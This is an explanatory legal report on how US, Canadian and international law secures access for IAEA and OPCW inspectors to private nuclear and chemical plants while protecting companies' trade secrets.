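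### The junkyard test

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger ran an automobile junkyard in Brooklyn. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers came in and asked for his license and his "police book", a record of the vehicles and parts he held. He had neither. The officers copied vehicle identification numbers, found that some vehicles were stolen, and arrested him. A New York law allowed the inspection without a warrant.

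By six votes to three, the Court upheld it. A warrantless inspection in a closely regulated industry is reasonable if:

- the government has a substantial interest in the regulation behind the inspection
- inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make that regulation work
- the law gives owners an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling them that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion

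New York had added its inspection rule only in 1979, but the U.S. Supreme Court treated automobile junkyards as part of the older junk trade, which had faced such inspections for at least 140 years. The Court also accepted that police needed to inspect by surprise, since stolen parts pass quickly through a yard. The dissenters warned that if this business counted as closely regulated, few businesses would not. New York's courts later rejected the exception under the state constitution, in *People v. Scott* (1992), though that decision does not limit federal inspections.

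### Hotels are not closely regulated

The dissenters' fear has not come true, at least in the Supreme Court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), motel owners sued over an ordinance that made hotels keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection clause.

Outside closely regulated industries, an owner must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review an inspector's demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. The Court did not think this would burden the police much. Most owners would consent anyway, and the police could otherwise issue a subpoena, which a hotel could challenge, or get a warrant without telling the hotel in advance.

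Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that in 45 years it had found only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Unlike those four industries, hotels did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed a license, but so did every other business in Los Angeles.

According to Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, the five-to-four decision appears to restrict the older doctrine on closely regulated industries. Lawyers for a company that wants to keep inspectors out can now argue that nuclear power is not on the short official list of such industries.

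### Radiation Technology, Inc.

The omission of the nuclear industry probably matters little, because the Supreme Court was listing industries from cases it had decided, and no nuclear licensee had brought it such a case. The best nuclear precedent involves a small company in Rockaway, New Jersey, that used radioactive cobalt-60 to treat medical, cosmetic and other materials.

NRC inspectors visited the plant without a warrant in October and November 1976. One visit began at 7:30 a.m., before senior managers had arrived, and the plant superintendent let the inspectors in. The inspectors reported high radiation levels, missing warning signs and poorly trained staff. The company's president, a physicist who represented it without a lawyer, argued that the evidence was unlawful because the inspectors had no warrant.

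In *In the Matter of Radiation Technology, Inc* (1979), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appeal board held that inspectors needed neither a warrant nor probable cause, because the company had no reasonable expectation of privacy in its use of nuclear material. The board noted that since 1946 anyone who wanted to use such material commercially had needed federal permission and had to accept inspections. The NRC's regulations on the material ran to more than 100 printed pages. The board also found that 7:30 was a reasonable hour for the inspection because the night shift was working when the inspectors arrived.

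The board belonged to the agency whose inspectors it was judging, so its opinion alone might not persuade a skeptic. But a federal judge reached the same result two years later, when the NRC sued the company over $4,050 in unpaid penalties. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Radiation Technology, Inc* (1982) summarizes the judge's ruling that the commercial use of nuclear materials is pervasively regulated and that the warrant requirement does not apply.

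These rulings are useful but limited. They came before *Burger* and *Patel*, and they involved American officials checking American safety rules. The superintendent had let the inspectors in, so neither decision settled what the NRC could have done if he had refused. The board also noted that the case might be different if the inspectors had wanted records that only the absent managers could readily produce. This caveat is serious for IAEA visits because they rely heavily on records.

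Power reactors are an easier case than a cobalt plant, because their owners would struggle to claim that they never expected an inspection. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require the owner to provide rent-free office space for government inspectors. At a site with one reactor, the space must fit a full-time inspector and a part-time secretary. Plants must also let inspectors in immediately once they have identified themselves and met the site's security and safety rules, and plant staff generally may not warn anyone that an inspector has arrived.

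### Does the test cover the IAEA?

A court could agree that nuclear plants are closely regulated and still ask whether inspections by the IAEA meet the three conditions in *Burger*.

The government's interest should be the easiest to show. Safeguards on American reactors helped bring other industrial countries into the nonproliferation treaty, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the government on foreign policy. A company could still argue that the safeguards prevent no danger at home, since the United States accepted them largely to reassure its trading partners.

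The case for inspecting without a warrant is weakest on necessity. The IAEA gives at least a week's notice before a routine inspection of a power reactor, which is plenty of time to get a warrant. The government already uses warrants for some chemical inspections on 48 hours' notice. A company could also cite *Patel*, where the Court rejected the argument that hotels would falsify their records if they had a chance to object. In *Dewey*, the Court deferred to Congress's decision that warrants would get in the way, but Part 75 was written by the NRC, not Congress.

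The government's best answer is that some IAEA inspections come with little or no notice, especially at plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone could move material while inspectors wait for a warrant, and a warrant for each visit would be an awkward way to authorize seals and cameras that stay in place for months. These arguments are reasonable for a fuel factory but less convincing for a reactor that had a week to prepare.

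A license condition is a fairly strong substitute for a warrant once the IAEA has selected a plant, because the company has written notice and the facility attachment limits where inspectors go on routine visits and what they measure. Without selection it is much weaker, because the IAEA has inspected so few of the licensed facilities it could choose from. In *Dewey*, the Court warned that inspections can be objectionable if they are so rare or unpredictable that an owner doesn't really expect one. A hospital or factory in the Caribbean that keeps some depleted uranium as shielding might say it never really expected a special inspection by the IAEA.

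A court would probably uphold routine inspections at selected plants without a warrant. If the owner objects to a special inspection of a place the IAEA has never visited, the NRC would be wise to get a warrant.

The same reasoning helps decide whether the two-hour visits under the Additional Protocol need a warrant, a question that U.S. Code section 8123 leaves to the Fourth Amendment. A locked workshop that services nuclear equipment on a reactor site probably falls within the exception. In an earlier case about the Callaway nuclear plant, the NRC's appeal board found no expectation of privacy in activities reasonably related to a plant's safe construction. Entering the office of an unrelated tenant on the same site without a warrant would be much harder to justify.

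If a court found that a licensee was not closely regulated, then under *Patel* the company should be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it risks a penalty. Part 75 would not fully meet that requirement. A manager who refuses an IAEA inspector can face prosecution, but the hearing on an order that changes a license lets the company object only to the general terms, not to a particular visit.

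Even a generous hearing on a fine might not be enough if it comes later. In *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that a licensee sued for an NRC penalty is entitled to a fresh trial, so the judge need not accept the commission's findings. But by then the company has already refused the inspection and risked the penalty. The NRC could fix this by letting companies object to an inspection quickly, before any penalty applies, though few would probably use the procedure.

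### Did the company agree to be inspected?

The Radiation Technology board relied on consent as well as close regulation. It quoted a line from *Barlow's* that a businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents" to the restrictions on him. But the two justifications are separate, and the cases support consent much less.

A license is neither necessary nor sufficient for a warrantless inspection. The Supreme Court upheld the search of Joseph Burger's junkyard because of the trade he was in, even though he had no license and so could not have agreed to inspections by accepting one. The Los Angeles hotels did need licenses, but the Court still gave them a right to object.

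Two appeals court decisions since *Patel* have likewise depended on how the government regulates the business. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), investigators from the Texas Medical Board had demanded patient records from a doctor's office on the spot. The Fifth Circuit held that medicine was not closely regulated for this purpose, even though doctors need a license, and that the doctor should have had a chance to object first. The investigators escaped liability because the law had not been clear enough. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a California massage business because it considered that industry closely regulated.

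Consent describes Part 75 especially poorly because the NRC can impose the inspection terms on a company that rejects them. A company that must accept the terms or stop operating a reactor it has already built does have a choice of sorts, but a judge would have good reason not to treat its acceptance as voluntary consent to a search.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from using a benefit, such as a license, to make people give up rights that it could not take away directly. A state can refuse a driver's license to someone with poor eyesight, but it can't require every driver to let police search their bedroom. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a Florida agency that wanted a landowner to pay for work on public land before he could develop his own. Such a demand must be connected to the effects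 of the project and roughly proportionate to them.

That test comes from property law, so it would not automatically govern an inspection clause. If a court applied it, the core of Part 75 should pass, because a duty to let inspectors count uranium is obviously connected to a license to hold it. A condition that let inspectors read all the company's email would be much harder to justify.

Two other Supreme Court cases suggest what a license condition can do. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), a New York mother refused a caseworker's home visit and lost her welfare benefits. The Court allowed this, partly because refusing was not a crime. By that reasoning, the government has a stronger legal position when it suspends a license for refusal than when it prosecutes the manager, though suspending a reactor's license is more drastic. In *United States v. Knights* (2001), a man on probation had signed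 a form accepting searches. The Court upheld the search of his apartment as reasonable and declined to decide whether his signature counted as consent.

The signature in *Knights* still mattered because it showed that the probationer knew he could be searched. A nuclear license similarly gives the company advance notice of inspections and limits them, as *Burger* requires. A company can also genuinely consent, as when a fuel company negotiates its facility attachment and accepts the resulting license amendment without protest. In a dispute, however, the NRC would do better to rely on the fact that the industry is closely regulated and use the license as supporting evidence.

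### Why chemical plants are different

Louis Henkin concluded in *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958) that the Constitution left room for extensive inspection, but he wrote nine years before *Camara*, when inspectors often needed no warrant. Edward Tanzman, a lawyer at Argonne National Laboratory, argued in *Constitutionality of Warrantless On-Site Arms Control Inspections in the United States* (1988) that the administrative search cases could support arms control inspections without warrants. *Burger* had been decided a year earlier, and the list of closely regulated industries looked as if it might keep growing.

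*Patel* makes that argument harder to apply to chemical plants. Making toxic chemicals can endanger the public, and many laws apply to the industry, but much of that law also covers other businesses. The OPCW's use of a lottery to choose plants further weakens the government's case. It gives a judge a good neutral reason to grant an administrative warrant, but it also means that a plant may wait many years for a visit or never have one, so its owner has little reason to expect inspectors. Congress was probably right to provide for warrants, at least for plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals.

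For a challenge inspection, an administrative warrant rather than a criminal one would probably satisfy the Constitution, provided that OPCW inspectors came to resolve a question about the treaty and prosecutors were not using them to build a case. Under *Barlow's*, an administrative warrant can rest on either specific evidence of a violation or a neutral plan. Under *Burger*, an inspection with a proper regulatory purpose does not become unlawful because it may turn up a crime.

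### Can a foreigner carry out a federal search?

Another objection is based on the Appointments Clause in Article II, which requires the President to appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's approval, though Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is such an officer and must be appointed under the clause. IAEA and OPCW inspectors work for international organizations, and no one has appointed them under Article II.

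John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor and former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, used the Appointments Clause to argue against the Chemical Weapons Convention in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998). He argued that searching private property to enforce the law is a serious exercise of government power, so the people who do it must be officers who answer to the President. The clause lets voters know whom to blame. If an OPCW inspector abused her position at an American plant, the President could not fire her.

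In September 1996, before the Senate voted on the convention, a Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on constitutional objections to it. The warrant rules that the Senate then insisted on dealt with the Fourth Amendment objection, but they did not make the inspectors American officers.

The usual reply is that the inspectors hold no American office and exercise no authority under American law that would require them to hold one. They look, measure and report to an organization abroad. They cannot fine a company, order it to change anything or compel it to admit them. The US Code gives those powers to American officials. If the inspectors want a chemical sample, only the director of the US National Authority can require the company to provide it, and the company decides who takes it.

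The reply seems right about formal power. Yoo's argument that the inspection itself is the intrusion is harder to answer. A company with a secret process may care much more about who sees its equipment than about who signed the warrant. And if the treaty obliges the United States to admit the inspectors, American approval could become a formality.

An escort therefore addresses Yoo's complaint only if American officials can refuse the inspector, not merely accompany him or her. The NRC can refuse an IAEA inspection, and the head of the American escort team can refuse an unreasonable request at a chemical plant. The President's veto over chemical inspections is hard to reconcile with the convention, but it strengthens the constitutional defense because it leaves the final decision with an elected official.

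A related objection is that Congress cannot delegate its power to a foreign body. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court considered later decisions by the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The court refused to enforce them as American law, partly because doing so would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation. If the OPCW's members agreed to double the length of inspections, an American company should not have to comply until American law changed.

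Choosing which plant to visit is a smaller power. The IAEA picks from a list the United States wrote, and the OPCW follows selection rules the Senate approved with the convention. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a federal telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept final authority. The NRC's control over IAEA inspections looks similar, although the case did not involve searches.

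No court appears to have ruled on an Appointments Clause challenge to IAEA or OPCW inspectors. Past practice supports the government, since Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored the gate of a Utah rocket plant for almost 13 years without becoming officers of the United States. But a practice can last that long simply because nobody with a good case has sued. A challenge to IAEA cameras could be a better test than a challenge to visits, because the NRC can approve the equipment before it is installed but no escort is present afterwards to object to what it records.

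## How are company secrets protected during an inspection?

An inspector checking quantities of uranium or chemicals may also see how a company lays out its production line, how hot it runs a reaction and who supplies its parts. Inspectors can't unlearn what they see, and no court can make it secret again once it is public, so the rules are meant first to limit what they see and then to stop them from passing it on. If both safeguards fail, American chemical companies have an unusual right to sue their own government.

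### Before the inspectors arrive

The US government can keep out an inspector it distrusts. Article 9 of the nuclear safeguards agreement, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, requires the IAEA to get US consent before assigning an inspector to the country. The United States can also object later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the IAEA's Director General can refer the matter to its Board of Governors. As with OPCW inspectors, only the government can object, so a company with doubts about an inspector should raise them before the team sets out.

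Under Section 75.13 of the eCFR, a nuclear company can also ask the NRC not to send its most sensitive papers to the IAEA in Vienna, if they contain information the company normally keeps confidential. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where IAEA staff can read the papers whenever they need to. This lets inspectors study a drawing without the IAEA keeping a copy that someone could steal.

The company must make this request when it submits the papers, identify the relevant passages and explain its reasons in full. A request to keep the papers from the public doesn't count unless it cites section 75.13, so without that citation a drawing could be withheld from the public and still be sent to the IAEA in Vienna. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. Where the safeguards agreements allow, it may withhold information from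 the IAEA altogether.

To protect a secret process step, a company can propose a special material balance area around it under section 75.10(b)(4). Inspectors can then measure what goes in and what comes out without observing the step itself. Suppose a fuel company has a secret way of pressing uranium pellets. In one month, 1,000 kilograms of uranium enter the area, 985 leave as pellets and 12 leave as scrap, while the stock inside stays the same, so three kilograms are unaccounted for. If the company's instruments could easily be off by that much, the inspectors can accept the balance without seeing the press.

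The method works because uranium doesn't vanish and the IAEA mainly wants to know how much of it there is. It would be little help to an inspector who needed to know what the company was doing inside the box.

### While they are inside

American escorts stay with both kinds of inspectors, but the inspectors also have their own duties. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, forbids its inspectors to ask for more than they need or to record unrelated things they notice by chance. The host government may point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The team must consider any proposal for protecting them, even one made halfway through the visit.

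Managed access puts these general duties into practice. For challenge inspections, Part X of the convention's Verification Annex lists several measures, such as removing papers from offices, covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors may have to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of walking through all of them. The host can also ask them to test a sample only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, so that the results show whether a nerve agent was detected, for example, but not what else was in the sample.

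Under Part 75, managed access applies to complementary access, but it must still let the IAEA accomplish the purpose of its request. Companies must tell the NRC in advance where they would need managed access, so raising the need for the first time during an inspection is probably too late.

Congress also put some business information off limits. Unless the convention requires it, section 6724 of the U.S. Code keeps chemical inspectors away from:

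- financial and pricing data
- sales and marketing data, except records of shipments
- personnel data
- research data
- patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- people and vehicles entering the site, and people and private cars leaving it

Section 8122 of the U.S. Code has a similar list for complementary access, but it lets the IAEA see production data in the financial records. Part 75 has no such list for ordinary nuclear inspections, where the main limit is the inspectors' purpose of checking the accounts for nuclear material.

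The list of exempt records protects less than it appears to. The convention may require a laboratory that makes small amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical for research to show some of its research records. More importantly, the list doesn't cover manufacturing methods. Section 6724 lets inspectors examine any "processes" and "controls" that bear on compliance, which are often worth more to a competitor than the price list. The same act treats process technology and operating methods as confidential business information. An inspector may therefore see a company's most valuable secret, and the company has to rely on her not to disclose it.

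### Samples

A sample can reveal much more than an inspector could by looking around. Before the Senate voted on the convention, Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told senators about an experiment in which her colleagues analyzed soil and water from near rocket propellant plants. They worked out what was in the propellant and details of how the plants made it.

To protect company secrets, Section 6724 forbids anyone to send samples from an American chemical inspection to a laboratory abroad, though an American laboratory can still analyze them. The rule protects companies well, but it weakens the inspection, because other governments must trust a result from a laboratory in the country under inspection. The United States would hardly be satisfied with the same rule in a country it suspected of making nerve gas.

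Nuclear licensees must ship accounting samples wherever the IAEA inspector asks. The risk to company secrets is probably small, since a competitor could learn little from a few grams of ordinary reactor fuel about the machine that made it. Under section 8161 of the U.S. Code, the Additional Protocol law doesn't permit anyone to give the IAEA "Restricted Data", the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and related matters.

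### After the inspectors leave

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterward, and the annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave. The organization must store such information securely, limit access to staff who need it and, as far as possible, keep it in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans that matter only to one site can stay locked up there. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

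Sharing data with other governments creates a further risk. The annex requires the OPCW to give its members the data they need to judge one another's compliance, including annual declarations, so a company's figures may reach officials in some of the 192 other member countries. Under guidance from the OPCW (2008), a document's classification determines how strictly the organization and its members must protect it, but a company has no practical way to check how a foreign ministry stores its documents.

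Article 5 of the safeguards agreement between the United States and the IAEA forbids the agency from giving information from its US inspections to any country, organization or person, although it can share specific details with its board and with staff who need them. The board may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the United States agrees.

A company's secrets could also become public through the government's files, because anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 6744 of the U.S. Code exempts confidential business information that the government acquires under the convention, and section 8131 does the same for information under the Additional Protocol.

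The chemical exemption has three important exceptions. Congressional committees can ask for the information. The government can publish it if it decides this is in the national interest, though it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing. And it must share the information with other federal agencies to help them enforce the chemical weapons act "or any other law".

That last exception undermines the rule that keeps Environmental Protection Agency employees out of chemical inspections. If the American escorts find evidence of illegal dumping, section 6744 seems to require the government to pass it to the agency.

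Under Section 6744, a federal employee who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years. The section also applies to OPCW staff, but they generally have immunity from prosecution for their official work. The OPCW's Director-General may waive that immunity in a serious case.

The Senate tried to make sure that the OPCW's Director-General would waive the immunity of employees who leak company secrets. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, summarizes one of the Senate's conditions in *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*. If the President determines that an OPCW employee has willfully leaked an American company's secret and caused a loss, he must notify Congress within 30 days. He then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. If he can't, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution to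 the OPCW's regular budget until certain conditions are met. The U.S. Senate (1997) also wanted an independent office to check every year that the OPCW was storing confidential information securely.

### Suing over a lost secret

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the OPCW isn't liable when its staff breach confidentiality. A company that loses a secret would normally have to pursue an inspector who has immunity and couldn't afford the damages. In the United States, 22 U.S.C. § 6713 lets the company sue the federal government instead for what the inspector did.

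Suppose a company in Ohio uses a secret catalyst to make a Schedule 2 chemical. OPCW inspectors visit the plant, and 18 months later a foreign firm starts selling the same chemical, made with what looks like the same catalyst. The Ohio company can claim that the inspection took its property without compensation. It can bring this claim against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, or in a federal district court if it seeks no more than $10,000.

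The company must first give the State Department at least a year's notice. The department uses this time to seek redress through diplomacy and the convention's procedures. The OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation if a government alleges a breach, but the annex gives a company no right to trigger one, so the company needs the department's help with this as well.

If diplomacy fails, the company must make a *prima facie* case, which means presenting enough evidence to win if the other side offers no rebuttal. It must show that an inspector or OPCW official disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorization. The court considers the value of the information, how easily others could obtain it, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The foreign firm's timing would therefore help the Ohio company, though a former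 employee or a supplier could also have leaked the catalyst.

The burden of proof then shifts to the government, which could find it difficult to prove that an inspector now living in another country didn't reveal the secret. The escorts' notes might be its best evidence. If they show that the inspectors never went near the catalyst, the government has a good defense.

The government can't rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that it must agree before anyone can sue it. It also can't argue that the loss served no public purpose, because section 6713 treats actions under the convention as serving one. The company can also sue for damages in a federal district court if the leak was a tort, a wrongful act such as stealing a trade secret. This may be the better route when an American escort is to blame, because the burden-shifting rule mentions only OPCW staff.

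### Consequences for those responsible

Section 6713 makes it American policy to recover the money. If an inspector was acting for her own country and it refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that country in federal court in Washington. The company can also sue the foreign firm that received the secret.

Sanctions apply for at least ten years to any foreign inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and to any foreign company that knowingly encouraged or helped the inspector to disclose the secret. These sanctions include bans on exports and American bank loans, and a freeze on assets in the United States. If the President finds persuasive evidence that a foreign government was knowingly involved, that country can lose arms sales, most aid and landing rights for at least five years. The President can waive sanctions on a country for national security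 reasons. Anyone under sanctions can also seek relief by paying full compensation.

The visa rules also bar a former OPCW employee from entering the United States if she willfully leaked a secret and the government was found liable for the resulting loss. Her spouse and young children can't enter either.

These penalties would probably deter a company that does business in the United States, but they could be unfair to an inspector. The government can lose the Ohio case simply because it couldn't disprove the company's claim. Section 6713 would then require ten years of sanctions against her, even though nobody had proved she leaked anything.

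### What a nuclear licensee can do

Nuclear licensees have no equivalent of section 6713. Part 75 doesn't create a right to compensation for a lost secret. Article 16 of the safeguards agreement covers claims between the United States and the IAEA, not claims by companies. Article 15 gives the IAEA the same protection Americans have under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents rather than stolen designs. The Additional Protocol law doesn't seem to provide compensation either, since its table of contents in the 2012 edition of the U.S. Code lists sections on confidentiality and enforcement but none on civil liability.

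A licensee would have to rely on ordinary law. It could sue a competitor for using a stolen trade secret, or try to hold the government responsible for a mistake by an NRC escort. An IAEA inspector would be much harder to sue because she has immunity. Oddly, a company whose license obliges it to admit inspectors has a weaker remedy than one that may refuse them under the chemical law. That law came 18 years later and faced far more opposition in the Senate, which may explain the difference.

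### The takings argument

The licensee could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its products. Federal law let the Environmental Protection Agency use the data when considering competitors' applications, and publish some of the data.

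The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's depended on what the government had promised when the company handed over the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing explicit about keeping such data secret | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke the promise without fair payment |
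| After September 30, 1978 | Only limited protection, which the company knew about | No |

For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto had voluntarily given up the data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration. The terms only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

A nuclear license looks like a similar exchange. A company that wants to make reactor fuel knows the IAEA may ask for its plant design, so handing over the design is unlikely to be a taking. But the company also relies on promises of confidentiality, including the IAEA's duty to protect industrial secrets. If the government itself published the design in breach of a clear promise, the company could compare its position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978.

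A leak by an IAEA inspector is a harder case because the Fifth Amendment restricts the American government, which doesn't employ the inspector. Courts also tend to treat an official's unauthorized act as a tort rather than a taking. Section 6713 avoids both problems for chemical companies by expressly covering takings that result from what OPCW staff do.

A chemical company also has a better constitutional argument than a nuclear licensee, because it receives no general license in return for its secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, reasoning that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides under a permit, was not a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for property.

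The takings argument probably won't keep inspectors out of either kind of plant. In *Monsanto*, the Court wouldn't block the agency's program, because the company could seek compensation afterward. But if a company's value depends on one secret, compensation after a long lawsuit may not make up for its disclosure.

### Leaks and practice inspections

International inspectors have sometimes broken confidentiality. In 2019, an internal OPCW assessment of an attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online, and investigators concluded the next year that two former inspectors had breached the organization's rules. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

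Both cases concerned war and politics rather than trade secrets, and the UN inspectors in Iraq worked under different rules from those of the IAEA and the OPCW. But they show that people sometimes break secrecy agreements when they believe they have a good reason to talk, and that a government can exploit inspectors' access. Commercial leaks are harder to count, because a company may never learn how a competitor caught up, or may prefer not to tell its customers if it does.

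Practice inspections provide more encouraging evidence. While countries were negotiating the chemical convention, Britain sent teams of its own officials to try challenge inspections at sensitive British sites, including military ones. It concluded that managed access could protect most secrets and still let inspectors do their work, and the trials helped shape the convention's rules. However, they tested the procedures better than they tested whether inspectors could be trusted, because British officials had little reason to steal secrets from their own country's sites.

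### Drug companies and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol in Geneva that would have added declarations and visits to private laboratories and factories. The chemical industry had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, but PhRMA, the American drug companies' trade association, opposed routine visits. It would accept inspections only where there was real evidence of a violation.

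The companies' best argument was that a microbe can itself be a trade secret. A drug maker may spend years developing a strain that produces a valuable protein, and a few cells on a swab could be enough for a competitor to grow its own supply. A small chemical sample might reveal a formula, but the competitor would still have to build a factory. Stealing the file that holds an AI model is more like stealing a microbe, because a copy is as good as the original.

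Microbes are also harder to account for, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one small vial. Inspectors can't learn much by comparing what came in with what went out, so they would have to look more closely at equipment and research, where drug companies keep many of their secrets. The companies also worried that the public might take a routine visit as a sign that they were making weapons.

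Supporters of the protocol replied that managed access could work here too. The draft let the host government decide much of the access during routine visits, and a visitor who takes no samples can't easily remove a microbe. British officials had run practice inspections at biological sites and thought it possible to protect commercial secrets there. Supporters also pointed out that drug factories already admit government safety inspectors, who see a great deal.

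The reply about samples is convincing for routine visits, though a team investigating a suspected weapons program might have to take some. The comparison with safety inspectors is weaker. An American safety inspector answers to her own government and can be prosecuted for leaking a trade secret, and the company accepts her visits because it wants to sell its drugs. A protocol inspector would have come from an international organization and offered the company nothing in return.

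In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put confidential business information and national security at risk and would do little to catch countries that cheated. It is hard to address both objections at once, because tighter limits on what inspectors may see also make it easier to hide a weapons program. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no routine inspections.

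## How do Canada, Britain and Euratom secure access?

Canada's regulations and licenses require companies to admit IAEA inspectors, much as the NRC's do. Britain gives IAEA and OPCW inspectors access by statute. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, who can enter a company's plant without asking the national government for approval.

### Nine words in a Canadian license

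Canada has no nuclear weapons, and its safeguards agreement, in force since 1972, covers all nuclear material in the country. Unlike the United States, Canada therefore can't choose which plants to offer for inspection.

Canada's *General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations* (2000) require every licensee to "take all necessary measures to facilitate Canada's compliance with any applicable safeguards agreement". A company that kept inspectors out could hardly claim to meet this duty, even though the wording doesn't mention them.

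The license also requires the operator to run a safeguards program. In June 2025, staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the national regulator, proposed a new license for the four-reactor Darlington power station in Ontario. Condition 13.1 of the draft in CNSC's *A Licence Renewal* (2025) reads: "The licensee shall implement and maintain a safeguards program." Darlington's owner, the provincially owned Ontario Power Generation, asked for a 30-year license, and CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2025) shows that the commission renewed it for 20 years that September. The CNSC largely standardizes its license conditions, so a private operator such as Bruce Power should face much the same wording.

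The draft handbook that accompanies the license lists giving IAEA inspectors "access and assistance" among the objectives of a safeguards program. The owner must follow the CNSC's detailed standard on nuclear accounting and get written approval before making any change to equipment, operations or procedures that would affect safeguards. CNSC staff can't approve a change that would harm Canada's compliance with its agreements.

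Another condition requires the owner to run the plant according to the measures in its license application, so a company that promises in it to help inspectors must do so. Part 75, by contrast, puts most of these details in the regulation itself. The Canadian method is easier to update, but a company has to read several documents to find out what it must do for the IAEA.

A licensee can object to some requests. If the CNSC asks it to install new equipment, for example, section 12(2) of the regulations requires it to state in writing whether it will do so, give reasons for any refusal and propose alternatives. A company that disliked an IAEA camera could suggest seals instead. But the licensee still has a general duty to help Canada comply.

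Under section 8(2)(c), the commission can suspend, amend, revoke or replace a license on its own initiative if the company breaks the regulations or a license condition. Breaking a condition is also an offense under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, punishable by fines of up to 1 million Canadian dollars and up to five years in prison. As in the United States, an order or a fine is more likely than a shutdown.

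### Canadian factories without a nuclear license

Canada had the same licensing gap that led the U.S. Congress to add warrants to its Additional Protocol law. Some companies can make reactor parts or do nuclear research without a license. Others can hold small amounts of nuclear material without one, such as up to 10 kilograms of natural uranium, even though the safeguards agreement has no minimum quantity and so covers that material.

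Until recently, the CNSC relied on these companies to provide information and access voluntarily. According to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (2025), the government decided that this was no longer enough because the IAEA had begun to look more closely at small quantities, research and manufacturing, and because the CNSC suspected that there were companies it didn't know about.

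Since March 25, 2026, section 30(10) has required these companies to "consent and submit to verification activities conducted by the Commission and the IAEA". This consent is mandatory. An unlicensed American maker of zirconium tubes can wait for a warrant before admitting inspectors, but its Canadian counterpart breaks the law by refusing the IAEA.

Refusing access falls in the middle of the CNSC's three categories of administrative penalty, with a maximum of 40,000 Canadian dollars for a company. There is no license to revoke, and section 30(10) provides no way for an inspector to get past a locked gate. A large manufacturer with a valuable secret might therefore choose to pay the fine rather than admit the inspector.

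Few companies are likely to face that choice. According to Canada Gazette, the new safeguards duties affect about 25 small licensees and unlicensed organizations, and the CNSC expects the IAEA to visit one to five of them a year. Each visit should take about ten hours of the organization's time. During consultations, one company asked how the CNSC would protect its proprietary information, and officials promised to store it securely and disclose it only to the IAEA. Most of the others seem to have been content, perhaps because many were already cooperating.

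The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms also prohibits unreasonable searches, but Canadian courts restrict regulators less than American courts do. In *Comité paritaire de l'industrie de la chemise v. Potash* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada let labor inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant because an employer in a regulated trade can expect only limited privacy. That reasoning would probably protect section 30(10), although an occasional visit to a small laboratory is harder to justify than routine inspections of a clothing factory.

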